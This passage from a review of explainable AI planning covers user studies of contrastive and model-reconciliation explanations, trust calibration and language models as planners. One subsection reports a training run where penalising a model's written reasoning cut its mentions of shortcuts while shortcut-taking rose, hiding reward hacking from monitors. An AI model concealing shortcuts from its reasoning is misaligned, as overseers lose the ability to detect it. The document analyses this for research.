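| The agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No, this is about the shop, not the cards |
| The agent's own card is available | Yes |
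| The agent prefers its own card to a colleague's | Yes |

The algorithm uses the foil to select which factors to include. It finds the point in the tree where the chosen action and the foil diverge, and drops the goals, conditions and choices above that point. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, assuming that someone who asks about this step had no objection to earlier steps. If the questioner names no foil, the algorithm collects the possible foils and keeps every factor that matters for at least one of them.

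Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive answers were than full answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees. When the full answer had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant as the full answer grew. He expected people to prefer the shorter answers and to benefit more from them.

### Preferred, trusted or neither

Winikoff recruited people online and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Of the 161 responses he received, he discarded 30 because the participants had failed at least one attention check, and another 27 because their answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent. That left 104 people, or about 35 per group.

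Each person read about two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue, in three scenarios each. In one, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it has no mixer. At the end, everyone saw both explanations for every scenario and chose one, including the people who had been shown no explanations until then.

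| What Winikoff measured | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive preferred in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference in any scenario |
| Trust in the system | Higher for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042) |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher in one scenario of six |
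| Confidence that the system acted correctly | Higher in two scenarios of six |

So people trusted contrastive explanations more, but did not consistently like them more. The difference in median trust was between a third and two thirds of a point on a five-point scale. It can't be stated more exactly because two subsections of the paper give different medians for the full explanations. The single result for understanding is weak because, with six separate tests, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will be significant when there is no real difference.

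The comparison with no explanation surprised Winikoff. Neither kind of explanation significantly raised trust above the level of the group that received none. In the two scenarios where people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, those given the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than those given none. Choosing the robot's explanations by preference could therefore lower people's confidence in its actions.

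Winikoff suspects that the choice of foil explains some of the preferences. In one of the two scenarios, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is "because I have a spatula". This explains why it did not toss the pancake. A person who never thought of tossing it may have wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment, but the filter had removed the relevant fact that the first side was ready. The other scenario seems to have the same problem. A drone with a low battery flies to a charging station, and the contrastive explanation is that it flew there instead of charging because it was not at the station. Most people would want to hear about the low battery, which appears only in the full version.

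The trust results also have weaknesses. The study removed people with inconsistent answers, which is a common precaution, but this meant selecting participants by the same trust scores that it then compared. In two of the drone scenarios, the full explanations say that the drone's task is to guide a first responder, which looks like a mistake because its job is to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave this factor out, so some of their advantage for the drone may come from omitting an error rather than from being short.

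### Pictures, search trees and directions

Winikoff did not test participants' understanding. Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) tested it directly in *VizXP*, a study of how to present the corrections that model reconciliation produces. They compared a text version with a visual one, which added a map of the places and vehicles and a diagram of what each action in the plan needs.

Model reconciliation requires information about what the user wrongly believes, so the researchers created the wrong beliefs themselves. They taught people a small delivery task with an error in it, such as the wrong starting place for the package, and asked them to make a plan. People who succeeded then received a correction, answered seven questions about it and tried to repair their plan. The researchers used the results of 169 of the 200 participants.

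| Measure | Visual | Text | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.022 |
| Repaired the plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time for a successful repair | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

The pictures helped people answer questions, but the study does not show that they helped them repair plans. Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly but failed to repair their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors and conclude that the questions measure understanding more accurately. The result could also mean that it is easier to know what is wrong with a plan than to work out how to fix it, and people who have to act on a plan need to know how to fix it.

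Two details make the comprehension result less certain. The paper reports the comprehension test for 193 people, although the analysis included only 169. The visual group had also made their first plan with the visual interface, so they may have learned more about the task before they saw any correction. Everyone received a correction in some form, so the study compares two ways of presenting explanations and can't show what either adds compared with no explanation.

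An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, relied on ratings alone. Their planner assigns passengers to shared vehicles using Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates each option by simulating many possible futures. A dispatcher can ask whether a passenger will arrive late, why another vehicle wasn't assigned, or what a longer search would show about that vehicle. The system translates the question into a logical formula, checks it against the simulated futures and fills in a text template. In one example, it answers that the passenger would be late in about 10% of the simulations, by 19 to 27 minutes.

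The researchers asked 82 people to compare these answers with a map and with a picture of the search tree. On a five-point scale, people rated the text higher than either picture for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. But the text included information that the map lacked, such as the range of possible delays, and let people choose which questions to ask. The ratings don't show which of these differences mattered. The researchers recruited participants through a mass e-mail network and their institute's Slack channels. About 60% knew at least the basics of the search algorithm, a share that is probably lower among dispatchers.

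The paper says people found contrastive answers the most detailed, but their overall average was the lowest, at 4.28, compared with 4.33 for factual answers and 4.35 for answers based on further search. Averaging the figures for the five scenarios instead puts contrastive answers slightly ahead, at 4.37. Individual ratings typically varied by about a point, so neither ranking means much. The participants' choices of question are more informative. They mostly asked factual questions in the simpler scenarios and asked contrastive ones more often when there were more vehicles to choose from.

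A third study, *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026), measured both opinions and behaviour. It examined explanations of how to do something, such as how to find a building, in four preregistered experiments (with hypotheses recorded in advance). First, 50 people saw 24 maps of small "dungeons" and wrote a message for each one to help a partner find a treasure. The partner would see only the area around their own position.

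To score the 1,200 messages, the researchers had a language model translate each one into guidance for a simulated traveller. The score of a message $e$ on a map $w$ is

$$U(e, w) = -\alpha\,\text{Replan}(e, w) - \beta\,\text{Len}(e, w) + \gamma\,\text{Succ}(e, w),$$

where $\text{Replan}$ is how often the traveller had to go back to the message for new guidance, $\text{Len}$ is the length of its shortest successful path, and $\text{Succ}$ is the share of attempts in which it found the treasure. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are not negative. The researchers then picked a good, a medium and a bad message for each map.

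Fifty new participants rated how helpful these messages were, another 50 looked for the treasure without a message, and 150 looked for it with one. Having any message shortened the path by 7.7 steps on average, and each improvement in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, shortened it by about 3.7 more. The ratings followed the same order, so opinion and performance agreed here, at least on average. On individual pairs of maps, better messages always received higher ratings but did not always make the path much shorter.

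The two measures also gave different results on what a message should contain. Messages that only described the treasure's location received an average rating of 25, compared with 62 for those that only gave instructions and 64 for those that did both. The difference between the last two was not significant overall, but on difficult maps the combination was clearly better. Zhou and colleagues think a landmark helps people recover after a wrong turn, whereas one misread step can spoil a whole list of directions.

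The raters could see the whole map, while the people looking for the treasure could not, so the two groups might not agree in other tasks. These messages also explain how to reach a goal, not why a planner chose a route. A new nurse told "Go through the hall, the ward is at the far end" would reach the ward quickly but learn nothing about the fire door.

### Testing what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of satisfaction or understanding report only people's opinions. They want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people can do. Their field is reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, but most of their tests would also work for planners:

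| Test | In the delivery task | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | The robot has the parcel. Where does it go? | Often easy to guess, and says little about a long plan |
| Identify the goal | Does the robot minimise cost or noise? | Needs several versions of the system with different goals |
| Say what change would alter the choice | What if someone leaves the fire door unlocked? | Unfair to compare if one explanation already contains the answer |
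| Do a task together | How many deliveries do the nurse and the robot complete in a shift? | People may do well without any explanation |

The third test can reveal misunderstandings that ratings miss. A nurse who has heard "the hall costs 8 and the corridor costs 9" may be completely satisfied and still expect the robot to use the hall when the door is unlocked. If she has also heard that unlocking the door costs 5, she can work out that the corridor plan would cost only 4 with the door already unlocked.

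Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that receives no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action. They would keep ratings, since people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, but they want researchers to check whether people who feel confident are also right.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) carried out such a check in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four versions of a program to play the video game Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked which goal the program was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

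| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they did little better than guessing when they used the description. When they were "very confident" in those answers, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second in accuracy. That accuracy came mainly from negative rewards, which revealed which program was trying to lose. The study had no attention checks after the start, and some participants said they were confused about what to do. But confusion alone would not explain why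 people did so much better with the video than with a description they rated about the same.

People can also be dissatisfied with explanations that help them. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), people were dissatisfied with pictures showing how a situation would have to change for a program to act differently, even though the pictures helped them identify the program's strategy. The pictures did not help them choose the right program for a job. Winikoff cites another experiment in which preference and effectiveness differed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) showed people what would have happened if a simulated car had taken its second-best action, and asked them to rank the priorities of the car's program, such as speed or changing lanes. People did best when they also saw the program's estimate of each kind of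 reward, which suggests that an alternative is more useful when it comes with a reason.

Finding a fault is a more practical test than guessing a goal. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot that failed to make coffee because someone had moved, removed or blocked an object. Everyone saw four snapshots of the robot's attempt. About half also saw generated pictures of what the surroundings should have looked like for the robot to act correctly. People who saw these pictures identified the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who didn't, and took no longer.

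That is a large effect, but the pictures nearly gave people the answer, since they could look for the difference between each picture and the real scene. In *ACTER* (2024), 60 people saw either how a program could have avoided a crash or, in the comparison group, only which past action it could have changed. They then diagnosed new crashes without any explanation, and the fuller explanations did not help. Applying what they had learned to other cases is closer to understanding the program than spotting a difference is.

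An objective test of explanations can still measure the wrong thing. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge the fat content of meals with the help of a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI explained its answers either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. When people only had to predict the AI's answer, they preferred and trusted the explanations that showed similar meals. When they had to judge the meals themselves, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they noticed the AI's mistakes better when it showed similar meals.

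How well people predict a system's behavior is therefore only an indirect measure of how well they use it. A prediction task makes people study the explanation, whereas a busy nurse may barely glance at it. The task also gives as much credit for predicting the robot's mistakes as for predicting its good decisions, although the nurse's job may be to stop the mistakes.

### Is higher trust a success?

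Many studies treat trust as a benefit in itself. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but they argue that the aim should be systems that deserve trust rather than trust itself. In Winikoff's scenarios, the pancake robot and the drone always acted sensibly, so more trust was justified. He therefore could not test whether contrastive explanations also raise trust in a robot that is making a mistake.

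In Singh and colleagues' experiment, a coffee robot failed in all four scenarios, yet people who saw explanations reported significantly more trust than people who did not. The researchers count this as a success. It may be one if people were rating their trust in the explanations, which would fit a question about being wary of "the tool". If they were rating the robot, the explanations increased their trust in a robot that had failed every time.

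A better aim is for people to accept a system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this appropriate reliance. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Suppose the robot proposes ten plans, of which two are bad. Given one explanation, a nurse accepts all ten, so she agrees with the robot 100% of the time and makes eight correct decisions. Given another, she accepts seven of the good plans and rejects one good plan and both bad ones, so she agrees 70% of the time and makes nine correct decisions. An experiment that measured agreement or trust would favour the first explanation.

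*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes a similar point about questionnaires. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do under the given conditions, so a general trust score can't show whether trust is well calibrated. Much research still relies on such scores.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can produce undeserved trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. In another study, on brain imaging, detailed and fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when it was wrong. The paper proposes making people actively check the advice, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong.

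Experience does not necessarily correct misplaced trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people learned to tell good AI advisers from bad ones only when they were told the right answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

Users of planners often get no such feedback, because a poor plan can still reach its goal. If the technician typed too high a cost for unlocking the fire door, the robot uses the hall even though the corridor would be better. The parcel still arrives every day, so the nurse never sees the better plan. If the robot explains that it avoids the corridor because unlocking costs 5, and she knows that 5 is too high, her trust in its plans should fall. A trust questionnaire would record this explanation as a failure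 even though it exposed the error.

An experiment can detect such a success only if it includes both good and bad plans and scores people on telling them apart. The map study of model reconciliation did this to a small extent, since some of its routes were not optimal.

### What small samples and toy tasks can support

With about 35 people per group, Winikoff's study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust only if the difference was at least roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. Its finding that explanations did not raise trust compared with no explanation is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one. Kumar and colleagues expect their difference in repaired plans to become significant in a larger study. If the true rates were 69.8% and 62.7%, they would need about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and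 they had about 80.

More participants would not make up for having few scenarios. In Winikoff's study, preferences changed direction from one scenario to another, so an average over the six scenarios is weak evidence about a seventh. The study by Zhou and colleagues is stronger here because it used 24 maps and its analysis allowed for differences between them. But all the maps were small grids, and the researchers note that real instructions involve larger goals and a chance to ask again.

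Easy scenarios may also make explanations seem less useful than they are. For example, people don't need to be told why a robot that is about to make pancakes takes the ingredients out of the cupboard. Winikoff cites a study in which people were less likely to follow a system's recommendations when the system explained them, possibly because they already knew what it told them. In the computer-generated trees, contrastive explanations shortened explanations most clearly when the full version had more than ten factors. The full explanations in Winikoff's experiment with people had only three to about seven, so it did not test contrastive explanations where they should help most.

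Online recruitment makes it easy to find a hundred participants, but they usually have no stake in the plan and no experience of the job. Researchers then often exclude those who paid too little attention. Fouilhé and colleagues kept only people who had used the explanations at least once. This makes sense for studying what explanations do for people who read them, but a hospital, for example, would also need to know how many nurses never open them.

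Random assignment still makes some of these comparisons informative. The fault-finding study shows that a particular kind of picture can help untrained people find a cause they would otherwise miss, and the dungeon study shows that better directions lead to shorter paths. Neither result depends on the participants being typical users. But typical users would be needed to support a claim that dispatchers will make better decisions, or a claim about plans on the scale of the freight company's 250 trucks, which people could not check by looking at a map.

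## Language models as planners and explainers

Most of the explanation systems described so far accept a fixed set of question types and answer in lists, colours or template sentences. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can handle questions in the user's own words. Researchers have used them for three different jobs: wording an explanation that another program has computed, guessing what the user believes, and making the plan itself.

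### Putting a computed explanation into words

Fouilhé and colleagues use a language model only as an interface between the user and the planning software. An ordinary planner finds the plans, and a formal explainer computes which goals conflict. Four copies of GPT-4.1-mini, each with its own instructions, handle the communication. One suggests questions. Another translates the user's question into one of six formal types, which the researchers collected from future users at a manufacturing company. A third turns new wishes into goals in temporal logic, and the last puts the computed answer into ordinary language.

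Suppose the delivery robot plans to go through the hall, and the nurse types "Can't it leave the hall alone?" The question translator should recognise this as asking why the plan does not achieve the goal $H$, staying out of the hall. The formal explainer takes the minimal unsolvable subsets that contain only $H$ and goals the current plan achieves, which here are delivering ($D$) and keeping the fire door locked ($L$). It then removes $H$ from each and keeps the smallest sets that remain:

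$$\min_{\subseteq}\,\{\,C \setminus \{H\} : C \in \text{MUS},\ C \subseteq \{D, L, H\}\,\} = \{\{D, L\}\}.$$

The robot can't stay out of the hall if it has to both deliver the parcel and keep the fire door locked. If the nurse asks how it could stay out, the explainer uses the minimal correction sets to report that she must give up either the delivery or the locked door.

Either translation can introduce errors. If the question translator picks the wrong goal, the nurse gets a correct answer to a question she didn't ask. To guard against this, the interface first shows her its interpretation of the question. The explanation translator might shorten the answer to "the robot can't stay out of the hall if it delivers the parcel", which is false because the robot could unlock the door and take the corridor. The formal explainer guarantees only that the computed sets are correct, so its guarantee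 doesn't cover errors in the translator's wording.

To test the system, the researchers gave 131 people a family-afternoon task like the one in the 2022 study by Eifler and colleagues, but with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. Participants had 15 minutes to find an achievable set of goals worth as many points as possible. One group used the language models, while the other chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers that listed every relevant conflict or correction. The researchers switched off the goal translator so that everyone worked on the same task.

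| Measure | Language models (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Questions per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The scores did not differ significantly, but people who used the language models rated the explanations significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. They also asked fewer questions, partly because of how questions were counted. "Can I add any other goals?" is one question to a language model but takes a separate query for each goal with the formal explainer. Counted as queries, their 11.4 questions came to 41.7.

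The language-model group clicked on suggestions for 61.7% of their questions, and "Can I add any other goals?" was often among them. A template interface could also offer that question as a button, so some of the higher ratings may be due to the suggestions rather than free conversation. Half the conversations ended after one question and one answer. People who asked more questions also scored higher in the language-model group (a correlation of 0.33), but not in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues find this promising, but it doesn't show that asking questions raised the scores, since more motivated people may have both asked more and tried harder.

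The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The question translator had identified both the type and the goal correctly in 91. In some of the other cases, it asked for clarification it didn't need. In others, it treated a new question as a follow-up and sent it straight to the explanation translator, which answered without a new computation.

They did not measure whether the summarised explanations were true. This is the most important gap in the evaluation, because a false summary would look to the user like the result of a formal computation. Participants never saw the plans, so the experiment couldn't reveal such errors indirectly either. One could check each summary by translating it back into sets of goals and comparing these with the computed ones.

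### Guessing what the user believes

Model reconciliation corrects a user's beliefs about the task, so it needs some idea of what those beliefs are. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* infers them from the user's question. The system runs on a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments with everyday tasks. Someone who asks "why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" takes it for granted that there is such a cup and that the robot is able to grasp it. The system searches the robot's records for the assumption that fails, in this order:

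1. If the robot's database contains no such kind of object, the answer is that the robot doesn't know it.
2. If the action is possible right now, the answer is that nothing prevents it.
3. If the robot has not located such an object nearby, the answer is that it can't see one.
4. If a precondition blocks the action, the answer names the precondition. Otherwise, the answer is that the robot has not been trained for this action.

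The language model mainly matches words, for instance "greenish cup" with an object recorded as a green mug. The records are explicit, and the actions have preconditions written in PDDL.

The user can also correct the robot, which the 2017 algorithms did not allow. If the robot won't open a drawer because its records list the drawer as already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the record. This helps when a camera has made a mistake, but it also lets the user's mistakes into the robot's records. For example, a nurse who wrongly insists that a fire door is unlocked could lead the robot to adopt a plan that fails because the door is locked.

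The researchers tested the system three times on each of 40 recorded or constructed episodes, which included a photograph, the robot's records and a user's question. Explanations were correct in 100% of runs when the robot had failed to locate an object, and in 78.8% when a precondition was unmet. Suggestions for recovering from a failure, such as where to move the wheelchair for a better view, were correct in 78.1%. A language model that saw the photograph but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three measures.

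Many errors came from the names in the records. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of unusual names raised the accuracy for unmet preconditions from 78.8% to 92.4%, though both figures come from only 11 episodes. All the accuracy figures average the judgements of one of the researchers and the same language model that had produced the answers, although the two judges agreed closely.

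A more serious limitation is that the evaluation compared the explanations with the facts of each scene, not with anyone's beliefs. A nurse who asks "why can't you take the corridor?" may think the fire door is open, or she may know it is locked and wonder why the robot doesn't unlock it. The answer "The door is locked" helps her only in the first case, but the evaluation would count it as correct in both. The researchers propose a user study as a next step. They also leave for future work any explanation of why a plan is optimal, so the system doesn't yet answer the question that model reconciliation was designed to answer.

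### When the language model makes the plan

Fox and colleagues considered planning a promising area for explainable AI because a planner works from an explicit description of the world. The user can inspect the same description and, in a small task, check the plan against it. When a language model makes the plan, there may be no such description, or there may be one that doesn't show how the model arrived at the plan.

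Language models can now solve difficult planning tasks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains and gave them to language models as PDDL, without any tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best classical planner, which had 30 minutes per task. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced every meaningful name. GPT-3.5 had solved none. These results are evidence against the claim that language models cannot reliably do complex planning alone, although Fouilhé and colleagues cite the paper in support of that claim.

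Ordinary planners still have advantages for some tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where one of the classical planners solved 34. Language models don't guarantee valid or optimal plans, so Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL, a program that Fox and colleagues had proposed for comparing plans. The test accepted any valid plan, even if it wasn't optimal.

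Most earlier methods of explanation still work if the task has a PDDL description. A program can extract the causal links from a language model's plan, or add a foil to the task and request another plan. These methods show how the plan relates to the task, but not why the language model produced it. Suppose an optimal planner and a language model both return the hall plan for the delivery task. The optimal planner returned it because no plan has a cost below 8. The language model may have compared that cost with the other plan's cost of 9, or it may have produced the hall plan because robots in its training text usually go through halls. The lower cost justifies the plan in both cases, but it may not be why the language model produced it.

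Users often describe a task in ordinary language, without a PDDL description. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 50 such tasks. They kept a PDDL version of each task hidden from the models and used it to check every action. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write out a complete plan. When the models acted step by step, and a single impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. When a task was unsolvable, the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of cases.

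These figures show one way explanations can go wrong. If the hall is closed and the key to the fire door is missing, a system that doesn't notice the problem won't explain why delivery is impossible, and may instead give a fluent explanation of a plan that can't work. The figures don't measure the best systems of late 2026, since the four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from an older generation.

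Without an explicit task, model reconciliation also loses one of its two models. The technician can't look up what cost the language model assumed for unlocking the door. She can ask, but the answer is newly generated text, and the assumption it describes may not have influenced the plan. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by having a language model explain an agent's behaviour from its observed states and actions alone. The method works for any agent, including one controlled by a neural network. But the result is a hypothesis about the agent, much like the nurse's guess that a robot unlocked the fire door to use the corridor.

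The language model can instead write the PDDL description and leave the planning to an ordinary planner. The technician can then find a wrong cost or a missing precondition in the file. Language models can also help correct such files. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies this task and notes that repairs can be understood as explanations. If a plan starts to work once the unlocking action is changed to make "door unlocked" true, the repair shows the technician what was wrong. The PDDL description restores an explicit model that the planner can use and the user can inspect, but somebody still has to check that it matches the hospital.

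### Does written reasoning explain the plan?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text might seem to provide the missing explanation, since it comes before the plan and can influence it. Corrêa and colleagues used this reasoning text to study how Gemini models solve planning tasks. In block-stacking problems, a model often put every block on the table and then built the required towers. When the names in a task were scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized the puzzle game Sokoban from its structure.

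Suppose the reasoning for the delivery task reads "The hall route costs 6 and the corridor costs 7, so I'll use the hall." This sentence contains two claims. The first is about the task, and anyone with the PDDL file can check it. The second is that the comparison determined the choice, which nobody can verify just by reading the text. One way to test it is to lower the cost of unlocking from 5 to 3, which makes the corridor plan cost 1 less than the hall plan. If the language model still returns the hall plan in repeated trials, the comparison probably did not determine its choice. The same method can identify the causes of an ordinary planner's choice, but a language model may need several trials because its answers can vary.

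Written reasoning is more likely to be informative when a model needs it to solve the problem. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*, a summary of research papers, reports that monitoring a model's reasoning remains effective for tasks that require genuine multi-step reasoning. If so, the written reasoning should reveal more about a plan for 250 trucks than about the delivery robot's four actions, which a language model could produce without writing any reasoning. But reasoning about large tasks is also much harder to read. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a dispatcher would need a separate explanation of reasoning that long.

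Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a high score that defeats the purpose of the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

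Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. The affected run was small, was not part of any production model and did not test explanations of plans. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of the shortcuts in its reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence of what a model is doing, but the absence of a motive from the text is only weak evidence that it played no part.

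Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding such penalties removes one source of distortion, but a model may also be able to change its reasoning on request. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling the content of its written reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues examined this model's reasoning for planning strategies. Their observations may well be accurate, since their tests gave the model no reason to hide its strategy, but readers cannot confirm this from the text alone.

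Developers who reward language models for explanations that users like could cause a similar distortion, making the explanations more pleasing without making them more useful or accurate. In the experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, the language models earned higher ratings without producing significantly better decisions. Developers could instead reward explanations that correctly predict what the model will do when the task changes. An explanation that cites the cost of unlocking the fire door would then earn the reward only if the model switched to the corridor once that cost fell below 4.

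## Why no shared standard emerged

### One answer under each definition

Suppose a nurse has every fact of the delivery task right except one: she believes the fire door is unlocked. She expects the robot to take the corridor, at a cost of 4, and asks why it went through the hall. The robot answers, "The fire door is locked." Whether this is an explanation depends on the definition:

| What counts as an explanation | Does the answer qualify? |
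|---|---|
| A causal link that gives an action its purpose | No. None of the hall plan's seven links involves the door. |
| A comparison with the plan she expected | No. The answer contains no other plan and no cost. |
| The smallest correction that makes the plan optimal in her mental model | Yes. The corridor now costs 9 in her model, and the hall costs 8. |
| An actual cause of the robot's choice of route | Yes. With the door unlocked, an optimal planner would have chosen the corridor. |
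| An actual cause of the delivery | Not by the but-for test. The parcel would have arrived through the corridor instead. |
| A conflict among goals | No. The answer mentions no goals. |

The answer is true and short, and a colleague would probably have told her the same thing, but it counts as an explanation under only two of the six definitions.

Theories of causation can also differ on what caused the delivery. Batusov and Soutchanski's chain of causes contains only the four actions that got the parcel to the ward, so it leaves out the locked door. Halpern's modified definition can count the locked door as a cause if the causal model has separate variables for using the hall and using the corridor. We may then imagine the door unlocked while holding the corridor unused, as it actually was. The robot then uses neither route, so the parcel never arrives.

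Under model reconciliation, whether an answer counts as an explanation depends on the listener. The same answer corrects nothing for the technician, and it is not enough for a nurse who also believes that unlocking has a cost of only 1. Under the causal-link definition, the answer is not an explanation for any listener.

A different answer only changes which definitions are satisfied. "The hall plan costs 8 and the corridor plan costs 9" is a contrastive explanation, but it isn't a reconciliation, because a model contains the costs of actions, not of whole plans. The robot could give both answers together, and for this nurse it probably should, but each definition would count only one of them as an explanation.

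### Attempts to put the field in order

In 2017, Fox and colleagues separated making sense of a plan, which they called plan explanation, from explaining why a planner made its decisions, which they called XAIP. Their own paper does not keep the two separate. Its first question, "Why did you do that?", is about the planner's decisions, but for an action in a long plan, they answer with a causal link showing that the action makes a later one possible.

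Two years later, one of the three, Daniele Magazzeni, helped to draw the boundary differently. In *Explainable AI Planning (XAIP)*, Hoffmann and Magazzeni (2019) called plan explanation the oldest branch of XAIP and named three other major themes: contrastive explanation, model reconciliation and human factors. They also wrote that it was too early to divide the field conclusively, and listed work that fitted none of the themes, including excuses for unsolvable tasks and research on lying.

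The four themes overlap. Human factors research is a way of studying explanations, and Hoffmann and Magazzeni acknowledge that many works under the other themes include some. Contrastive explanation covers both replanning, which presents a single alternative, and dependencies among plan properties, which hold for every alternative. Hoffmann and Magazzeni prefer to use dependencies in their own work, because a single alternative may differ from the original plan in ways unrelated to the question. Even so, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a review of surveys on explainable AI in general, soon listed all four themes as the major trends in planning.

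In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues instead sorted explanations by what they are about: the algorithm, the model or the plan. They divided the model-based class further according to what the listener lacks. Write $\mathbb{A}$ for the planner, $\Pi$ for the task, $\tau$ for a property such as optimality, and $\mathbb{A} : \Pi \times \tau \mapsto \pi$ for the statement that the planner, given the task and the property, arrives at the plan $\pi$. In inference reconciliation, the user has the right task but her own reasoning, $\mathbb{A}^H$, doesn't get her to the plan, and the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ helps her get there:

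$$\mathbb{A}^H : \Pi \times \tau \not\mapsto \pi, \qquad \mathbb{A}^H : \Pi \times \tau \xrightarrow{\ \mathcal{E}\ } \pi.$$

In model reconciliation, the explanation instead corrects the task she has in mind, $\Pi^H$:

$$\Pi^H + \mathcal{E} \to \hat{\Pi}^H, \qquad \mathbb{A} : \hat{\Pi}^H \times \tau \mapsto \pi.$$

The most useful distinction in any of the classifications is between answers that correct a fact and answers that show what follows from the facts, which are easy to confuse. "The fire door is locked" helps a nurse who has a fact wrong, while "8 against 9" helps one who has the facts but hasn't done the arithmetic.

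The survey's categories still overlap. One table marks model reconciliation as not applicable to domain designers, the people who write task descriptions, but the text describes a system that uses it to show these same people why their task has no solution. Partly because the survey had a six-page limit, Chakraborti and colleagues also exclude plans that fail because the world differs from the description, explanations during execution, agents that choose their own goals, and plans designed to need no explanation. These exclusions remove most questions about the actual causes of an outcome, as well as the two questions about replanning among the six that Fox and colleagues had listed.

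The same work can therefore end up in very different places:

| Work | Theme in 2019 | Class in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs from causal links | Plan explanation | Model-based, inference reconciliation |
| Plans that account for observations | Plan explanation | Plan-based |
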